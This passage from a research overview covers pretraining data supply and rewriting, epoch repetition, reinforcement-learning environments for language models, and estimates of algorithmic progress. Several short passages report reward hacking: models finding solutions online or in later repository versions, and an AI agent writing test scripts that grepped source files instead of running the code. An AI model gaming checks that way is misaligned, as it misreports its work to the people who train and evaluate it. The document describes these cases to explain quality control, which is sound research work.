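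*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes textbook-style text like phi-1's from rephrased web text, in which a model rewrites an existing page. Rewriting lets developers draw on the variety of the web instead of relying on a model to generate topics. Nemotron-CC is a large example, with 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens out of 6.3 trillion, according to NVIDIA. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which also rewrites web pages in various styles, reports better results than other public synthetic data but warns that no single factor is enough to produce those results.

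Niklaus and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison so far of ways to rewrite web text for training. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half original web text and half rewritten, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM alone scored 13.8. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, so plain paraphrase didn't help. Turning pages into tables with a question and answer gave 14.8, and turning them into mathematics problems with worked solutions gave 15.3. A rewriting model of 1 billion parameters did about as well as one of 27 billion. This suggests the gain comes mainly from reorganising the text, since a larger model would have added more knowledge of its own.

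Niklaus and colleagues used these findings to build FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens rewritten from FineWeb. Its best version scored 17.2. They also found that replacing half of a training set of top-rated pages with rewritten low-rated ones raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. Rewritten top-rated pages scored higher, at 14.3, which fits BeyondWeb's advice to start from good sources.

The criticism of Phi also applies to this work, though less strongly. The table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test that asks questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM. Since each benchmark counts for about a twelfth of the average, this adds about 1.6 points, nearly half of FinePhrase's lead. Every rewritten table comes with a question and answer, so the models trained heavily on something close to the test. On HellaSwag, the same format lowered the score from 9.3 to 7.7. Leaked answers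 are an unlikely explanation, because the rewritten text overlapped with the benchmarks less than the original pages did. Niklaus and colleagues call for separating general data quality from "benchmark-format alignment". Estimating a compute multiplier for rewritten data therefore requires tests in several formats, or the multiplier may largely reflect practice at answering questions.

### How much human text is left

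Filtering and rewriting both start from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of that supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024). They multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of text per page and divided by 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

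Developers can't use all of this text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of it is good enough after duplicates are removed, and that repeating it in training could increase its effective size up to fivefold. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in 2028. The full range was 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers keep training models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

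The same trend implies datasets of nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. Marin's pool of 25 trillion is well below that, but the leading companies don't publish their totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest datasets have grown that fast.

An earlier version of the estimate, cited in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), had high-quality English text running out by 2024. The updated version argues, based on RefinedWeb, that careful filtering can make up for the lower average quality of web pages. Better filtering can therefore increase the amount of usable text as well as its quality.

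Sources outside the web add relatively little text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, which contains 242 billion tokens, less than 2% of FineWeb. Images and video are more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, but these figures don't measure how much either would help a model with language.

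### What repeating text buys

An epoch is one pass through the corpus, and a developer who runs short of text can train for several. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what extra epochs are worth. Their largest model finished with a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have done as much good:

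D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 are worth about 10.5. More epochs can never raise the total above 16 times the original corpus. They also found that adding Python code to scarce text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests in ordinary language.

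Newer measurements are less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run both with a single epoch on the same text and with an equally long run on new text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after a number of epochs close to

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24,

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, repeats included. This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10.6 at 300. Under the 2023 formula the same point comes only after about 25 epochs. One reason for the gap is that the older formula can't represent a model that gets worse with more repetition, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

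If a corpus is used for 5.5 epochs and repeated data is worth half as much as new data, repetition stretches the corpus about 3.3-fold, near the low end of what Villalobos and colleagues allowed for. The models were small, with at most 361 million parameters in the main experiment. In a separate experiment with a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the corpus grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. Leading developers are closer to the fixed-corpus case because their models are growing faster than the web.

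### Fixed text and plentiful compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that put the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold each year and the growth of web text at about 3%. The paper therefore examines how well a model could perform with a fixed corpus and no limit on compute. Its experiments used just 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse, because they fitted the training text too closely.

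Two changes helped. The first was to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that, as the number and size of the models grow without limit, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes together. A more practical option is to train a single model to imitate the others. A model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight others, retained 83% of the gain from averaging.

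The gain counts as algorithmic progress, but 5.17 isn't a compute multiplier. The methods save text by using far more compute, so they would add nothing to a forecast in which text is plentiful. Once text runs out, they could let models keep improving as compute grows.

Developers can also get more out of a fixed corpus by changing the data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) starts by having a model rewrite each document many times as an encyclopedia article, then trains on the rewrites and the originals together. Developers can also filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when the data was repeated enough times, the larger of its small models did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on filtered selections from it.

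### The main datasets in order

Sizes are approximate. Text corpora are in tokens.

| Year | Dataset | Size | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | ImageNet | 1.3 million training images in the common version | Labels from paid online workers, at large scale |
| 2019 | OpenWebText | 9 billion | Web pages chosen through Reddit links and votes |
| 2019 | C4 | 160–360 billion | A whole Common Crawl snapshot, cleaned by simple rules |
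| 2020 | The Pile | 340 billion | 22 sources, most of them curated |
| 2022 | LAION-5B | 5.85 billion image–caption pairs | Captions from the web, with a model to remove poor matches |
| 2023 | Phi-1's training data | 7 billion | Textbooks and exercises written by a model |
| 2023 | RefinedWeb | 5 trillion (600 billion public) | Web text alone, with strict removal of duplicates |
| 2024 | FineWeb | 15 trillion | A published test of each processing step |
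| 2024 | FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | A classifier for educational value, trained on a model's ratings |
| 2025 | Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text |
| 2025 | Ultra-FineWeb | 1.1 trillion | A cheap classifier, with trials to choose its examples |
| 2026 | Common Corpus | 2 trillion | Only uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text |
| 2026 | FinePhrase | 486 billion | Web pages rewritten as tables, problems, FAQs and tutorials |
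| 2026 | OPEN-1B's mix | 450 billion | Public sources for a fully auditable training run |
| 2026 | Marin's pool | 25 trillion before processing | 152 public datasets, with proportions set by about 1,000 small runs |

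## How training environments have changed since 2015

Reinforcement learning gets its data from environments rather than from a corpus. In 2015, most environments were games or robot simulations. AI companies now train models in copies of code repositories, websites and office software, and they increasingly use AI systems to build those copies.

### Games and simulated worlds

Atari games were the best-known environments of the mid-2010s. In Breakout, a program takes the screen image as input, moves a paddle left or right, and receives points as its reward when the ball hits a brick. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces this line of work to 2013, when Mnih and colleagues combined a neural network with a method called Q-learning and reached superhuman scores on some of the games.

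Before OpenAI Gym, researchers had several collections of environments, each with its own software. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put Atari games, board games, simulated robots and small textbook problems behind one interface with two main commands. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. Training code that used these commands could run in any of the environments. Gym became the de facto standard, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on its successor. Some environments for language models still use the same two commands.

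Researchers usually tested a program on the game it had trained on. Brockman and colleagues warned that without hidden test environments, it was hard to tell whether a method worked in general or its developers had tuned it to the listed problems.

A program that has mastered a fixed game also has little left to learn from it. Self-play, which AlphaGo Zero used for Go, avoids this because the opponent improves along with the learner. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, in the same way. It trained for about ten months, mostly against its current self and partly against older versions, and beat the world champions in 2019. OpenAI could run as many matches as its compute allowed, and the rules of the game determined who won, so nobody had to write tasks or grade attempts. But all this experience came from one game, and OpenAI's engineers still programmed some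 decisions by hand, such as which items to buy.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) tried to make the experience more varied with XLand, a 3D simulator that automatically generates new worlds and multiplayer games. The training process chose tasks according to how well the agents were doing, and each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the games held back for testing, but they could not do tasks outside the simulator, such as reading an email or repairing a program.

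### Rewards for language models

A language model can attempt almost any task that people can describe in words, but most requests don't come with a score. To train InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used rewards from a second model, called a reward model, that predicted human preferences. The environment was minimal, since the language model only read a prompt and wrote an answer. The reward model was the weak point, because a language model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly.

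Software can check answers in mathematics and programming more cheaply and reliably. Barber and Denain interviewed people across the industry for Epoch AI in 2026. They trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems whose answers software could check.

OpenAI published few details of o1's training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, revealed more about its model R1, introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations in between. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's graders were simple rules that compared the final answer with the correct one, ran the code or checked the format. R1-Zero learned to reason, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.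 For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples, and in the last stage brought back preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimate that R1 was trained on roughly 600,000 problems, which would take a person only about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. They estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A run with a thousand times as much compute would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if it repeated them as often as R1's did. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments and would profit from such demand, but the estimate shows why developers looked for larger sources of tasks.

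### Repositories, websites and offices

The code-hosting site GitHub was one source of training tasks, since it records millions of software changes, many with tests. *SWE-MILE* (2026) begins its history of these tasks with SWE-Gym, which turned real bug reports and feature requests into tasks with automatic tests. R2E-Gym then generated tests automatically, and SWE-smith inserted new bugs into working programs, which raised the number of tasks to tens of thousands. Later collections covered 20 programming languages and approached a million tasks.

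Websites are harder to use as training environments because they change and often block automated visitors. *WebHarbor* (2026) found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live-website benchmark, and that site changes had made 22% of the tasks in another outdated. To avoid these problems, it introduces working copies of 153 sites, where an agent can log in, book a trip or buy something. Each copy then returns to its starting state in about seven seconds.

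Training environments for office work combine many records and tools. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the customer support department of a fictional computer-parts retailer, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. To decide on a refund, an agent may have to look up the purchase date, the return window and the condition of the product. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model checks the agent's answer against them. The environment also reproduces some of the pitfalls of real office software. One search tool returns at most ten results without indicating that there are more, and GPT-5.2 treated the first ten orders as the complete list.

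### Inside one coding task

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes 1,000 repository tasks from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Each task starts with a real software project, frozen at one saved version inside an isolated container. Task developers must keep the answer out of the container. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the project's version history from the tasks it covers, because a model could find the finished change there.

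The prompt specifies a change to make and lists its requirements, including what must stay the same. The model types commands to read and edit files, run programs and see the output, but it has no access to a reference solution or the tests for the new behaviour.

When the model stops, two groups of tests run. "Fail-to-pass" tests check the requested change, and they fail on the original code. "Pass-to-pass" tests check behaviour that already worked. The score is

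R = g × (number of fail-to-pass tests passed) / (total number of fail-to-pass tests),

where g is 1 if every pass-to-pass test succeeds and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new tests scores 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks a single old test scores 0, so the model can't gain by trading old features for new ones.

Partial credit distinguishes a nearly correct attempt from a useless one. On a benchmark task of the same form, with 20 requirements, the untrained model put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 new tests. If it broke nothing else, its score under this formula is 0.88, whereas a pass-or-fail grader would give it 0.

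Finally, the scores change the model's parameters. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an "advantage", which measures how its score compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁…R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁…R_G).

The update makes the text and commands in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. It excludes program output, which the model didn't write. Mehta and colleagues used groups of eight attempts and ran 16 tasks at a time.

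### Why a task needs mixed results

If all attempts at a task get the same score, each score equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. The training code then sets the advantages to zero, and the model learns nothing from the task, whether the attempts all failed or all passed.

If a model's pass rate on a task is p, the chance that a group of G independent attempts all pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 66% at a pass rate of 5%, 43% at 10%, and less than 1% at 50%.

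Larger groups make harder tasks usable. At a 2% pass rate, the chance that 64 attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73,

or about 73%, compared with 15% for eight attempts. If exactly one of the 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13, so the update strongly favours whatever the successful attempt did. The drawback is that the developer pays for 63 failures to get it.

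Jiaxin Zhang (2026) makes a similar point in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* using the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, p(1 − p), which is largest when the pass rate p is 50%. Zhang therefore distinguishes how hard a task is from how much a model can learn from it, and cites SWE-smith, which found that difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task but not how much the task helped in training.

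Barber and Denain's interviewees use a wider range in practice. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become learnable as the model improves. But a 0% pass rate can also mean that the task is broken, so a developer may need a person to solve it first. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, only 6% of groups of eight attempts would have the same result on every attempt, so developers likely drop these tasks because harder ones make better use of the compute.

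A collection of tasks loses value as models improve and pass more of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removed coding tasks that a reference model solved reliably. GPT-6 Astra already passes about 95% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks according to an AI judge, and 83–87% according to the scripted checks. These tasks can still train small models, but a leading developer would need harder ones.

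### Prices and quality control

Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment startups, smaller AI labs and leading developers. Many of them sell environments, and the market is secretive, so the prices they reported are rough estimates.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely about $20,000, for very complex coding tasks |
| Replica of a simple website | About $20,000 |
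| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI developer | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The $20,000 figure for website replicas comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee. A replica can support hundreds of tasks. If one costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each task. Coding environments more often contain just one task, because preparing another version of a repository is relatively cheap.

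Cheap tasks can cost developers more in the end if they are faulty. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning, so a faulty $200 task could waste twelve times its price in compute.

The interviewees' main concern about quality was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the repository. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Preventing reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

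Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good work either. One researcher noted that programs that pass the same tests can differ in design quality, which the tests don't measure. Another complained that many website replicas are too buggy to be useful.

The main bottleneck was keeping quality high while producing more tasks. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher worried about contractors who use language models to write tasks and don't verify the results. Developers therefore can't get more good tasks simply by hiring more people to write them.

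### Environments built by AI

In several 2026 projects, AI systems did most of the work of building environments. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with the names of 100 popular internet domains. GPT-5 used these to describe 1,000 apps and write ten tasks for each. It then wrote a database for every app, sample records, tools for the agent, and code to check the results. If the code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again. The stages together cost about $57 per 100 samples, or less than a dollar each, while a task bought from a vendor usually costs at least $200.

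When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 100 of these low-cost environments, it found bugs in 83% of them, though the bugs blocked only 11.5% of the tasks. Training on the environments still raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of how well models use software tools.

Wang and colleagues also varied parts of the environment separately. The same model scored only 52.5 after training on the same tasks with GPT-5 imitating the apps' responses instead of the apps running as real code. With working apps, the score was 55.5 when a language model alone judged the attempts, 60.0 when code alone checked them, and 65.9 when the language model could also see the results of the code checks. These gains count as data progress under the test for classifying improvements, because the training method stayed the same.

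For *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 33.3 million proposed code changes from GitHub, selected about a million suitable ones, and used an AI agent to turn them into tasks. For each task, the agent had to write a script that failed on the old code and passed on the new code. The agent sometimes cheated by writing a script that searched the source file for the new lines instead of running the program, so a second check rejected such scripts. The project produced 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. Some tasks have vague descriptions or tests that don't match the request. An AI reviewer designed to find these faults was right on only 79% of human-labelled examples.

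AI-built websites often look finished but have features that don't work properly. In a pilot with 26 sites, *WebHarbor*'s human reviewers found broken or shallow features in 14. The project kept human review, with two or three rounds per site, each taking one to two hours. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) automated the checks and repairs instead, which raised the share of feasible tasks across 500 generated sites from 48.6% to 94.8%. Simpler sites can be generated in larger numbers. *Weblica* (2026) used 2,560 generated sites with 44,227 tasks for training, but these sites have no server or database.

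A model can write tasks that it can't yet solve, because writing a task and checking the result can be easier than finding the solution. In a sample of 50 synthetic tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's own model solved 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%. The company later added more quality control. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several agents attempt each new task, and another inspects their attempts for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also builds new environments from model failures that its employees report.

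Other systems adjust the difficulty as the model learns. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) estimates a model's pass rate on an existing task and then chooses how to rewrite the task. The methods it compares used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or less than 30,000 tokens per environment.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) trained one model both to design environments and to solve them. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and the designer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it. The designer therefore gets no reward for environments that are impossible even with the hint or easy without it. This resembles self-play in Go, where the opponent always matches the player's level. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight held-out benchmarks than the best alternative with fixed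 environments. The method still depended on giving the designer human-written documents from a pretraining corpus.

### Transfer to other tasks

For a forecaster, improvement on tasks outside the training environments matters more than improvement on the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained a coding model on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks. It rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as the training tasks, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for larger features. It also completed 5 of 20 projects that can take hours, up from 1. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the new tests. On the newly solved tasks that the researchers read, the trained model checked its work more carefully against the request, which suggests that it had learned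 better working habits rather than new facts.

Such habits may transfer between professions. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points. Both experiments come from Surge AI, which sells such tasks. Both compare a model only with itself before training, so they don't show whether cheaper tasks would have worked as well.

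Models often improve less outside their training environment. After training in the simulated computer-parts retailer, one model improved by 11.4 points on unseen tasks from the same company, but by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks.

*WebHarbor* shows that the choice of training environment can determine whether training helps or harms performance elsewhere. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on cloned websites, using the same starting model and training method as an earlier project that had used live ones. The new model averaged 75.8 on two live-web benchmarks, compared with 70.6 for the earlier one. The earlier scores come from that project's own report, so changes to the websites since then may explain part of the gap. On WebArena, a separate set of self-hosted sites, training on live websites had lowered the score from 26.1 to 20.4, while training on the clones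 raised it to 28.8.

Training environments do not always need to be realistic. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds generated by simple rules, and the agents' skills transferred to searches about the real world. But Zhang's overview reports that training on generated command-line tasks did little to improve a small model's performance on a human-written benchmark unless the model had first learned from demonstrations.

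A greater variety of environments seems to help, up to a point. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks to one environment can't replace adding environments, because an agent also has to learn to adapt to new rules. Wang and colleagues' results fit that argument. Training in 10 of their generated apps made a small model worse, while 100 improved it substantially and 526 improved it further. In another project that Zhang describes, average scores roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then levelled off.

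Adding environments also helped less on harder tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on generated apps gained 26.7 points on BFCLv3 tasks that needed few tool calls but only 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

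## Estimating how fast data and algorithms improve together

Developers usually change data and algorithms together, so the results of released models show only the combined effect. Researchers have measured this effect in two ways. One is to track how the minimum training compute for a fixed level of ability changes over time. The other is to fit a formula that relates ability to compute and date. Both are observational, meaning they use models that developers had already built for other purposes.

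### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed level

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the first method to image recognition. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which is a halving about every 16 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year. All the models trained on the same dataset, so this estimate largely leaves out data progress.

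The estimate depends heavily on the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to add little. For a hard target, old methods might need an impossible amount of compute, so newer methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, applied the same method to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took capability scores from an index of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most showed it falling by a factor of about 60 a year.

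Lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. One of Scher's implied a 30,000-fold reduction in compute each year. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability.

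Comparing two models that are years apart gives lower rates. Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, which implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The post's guess is that this combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from engineering for particular hardware, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by 40× together over seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

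### Fitting a formula that includes time

Ho and colleagues used the second method in 2024. They added the date to the standard formula for loss:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀)).

As before, L is the loss, E is the part of it that no model can remove, N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and Y and Y₀ are the publication date and a reference date. The other symbols mean:

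- A and B set the size of the two errors, one from having a limited model and one from having limited data.
- α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- α_year and β_year determine how quickly the same errors shrink over time when N and D stay fixed.

Comparing the last two pairs of constants gives the yearly savings. In one year the data error falls by a factor of e^(β_year). To get the same reduction by adding text, a developer would have to multiply D by e^(β_year/β). Effective data therefore doubles every (β/β_year) × ln 2 years, and effective parameters double every (α/α_year) × ln 2 years. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

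Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to results on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard test text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with the interval running from 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

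Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on this figure because their dataset contained no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving. Gundlach and colleagues later traced most of the estimated saving to a few scale-dependent changes.

Better data enters the estimate through β_year, which rises in the same way whether developers improve the data filter or the optimizer. Nearly all the measured software gain may be in this ambiguous term. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of models using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order of adding the factors. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, data efficiency accounted for 16.8% of the improvement, parameter efficiency for 2.1%, and growth in model size and training text for the rest. The split between the two kinds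 of efficiency is fragile, as Ho later acknowledged.

The choice of test text may also hide some data progress. Training on worked mathematics problems can raise benchmark scores without making Wikipedia much easier to predict, and a fit to loss on Wikipedia would miss that gain.

Fitting a formula uses many more models than tracking those that need the least training compute, and it averages over levels of ability. But the estimate depends on the formula being accurate, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the assumed scaling law is unlikely to be exactly true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the usual approach is wrong if improvements mainly help large training runs, because some of the gain credited to time then depends on growth in compute.

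### Using many benchmarks at once

A single benchmark is soon too easy to distinguish new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, gets around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It predicts each score as

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

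A second formula relates capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln F + q.

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and q (written b in the paper) is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, q rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly compute multiplier is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

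The estimate of k comes from twelve models from one company, and the multiplier is very sensitive to it. The slope from Llama 2 gives a multiplier of about 4, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Including statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50. The central estimate also rises to 9 if q is measured on the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable ones. As a check, the researchers tracked the cheapest models directly and got a central estimate of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

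### Distilled models and uncounted compute

Both methods usually count only the compute in a model's own training run, so they understate the compute used to produce distilled models and models trained on synthetic data generated by a stronger model.

The size of this effect depends on what the test measures. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Qwen2.5 models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1 needed several times less pretraining compute for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The article's guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. It also notes that distilled models may do especially well on benchmarks, and that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse when a task needs a lot of factual knowledge.

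Researchers disagree about whether to include such models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* removed those it could identify, because their own training compute doesn't explain their ability. Scher kept them when estimating catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has, because developers who are catching up can learn from that model.

Whether to include distilled models depends on the forecast. A government that wants to know when a small developer could reproduce a dangerous ability should include them. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about restraining advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and warns that limits on training compute would have to keep falling. A forecast of the most capable model should exclude distilled models, since nobody can distill a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers often don't disclose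 whether they used distillation, so removing every distilled model is impossible.

Critics have argued that Scher's rates are too high even for catch-up. One objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model used a lot of compute for their ability, which made later models look more efficient. When Scher removed those two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so they don't explain most of the result. Other objections are harder to rule out. Recent models have had more chance to train for the benchmarks, and reasoning models reach high scores partly by using more compute when they answer. Most of the compute figures also leave out post-training. Scher thinks post-training compute was less than 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of models in the data, but it was much larger for a few, including Grok 4.

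### Whitfill's objection

The fitted formula also assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the result.

Suppose companies with larger datasets also have better software. Their models have lower losses for both reasons, but the formula includes only the size of the dataset, so it overestimates the effect of size. A year of software progress then looks equivalent to a smaller increase in data than it really is, and the estimated rate is too low. The estimate is too high if companies with better software use less data, which could happen if a company that is already ahead sees little reason to pay for a larger dataset. The same argument applies to model size, and so to compute.

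In Whitfill's simulation, the true rate was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these estimates depend on how much software quality is assumed to vary.

Whitfill also offers some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Controlled experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the fit underestimates the benefit of extra data by that much, it overstates the growth rate about ninefold. If the rates for both data and parameters were one-ninth as high, compute requirements would halve every 6.3 years instead of every 8.4 months. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

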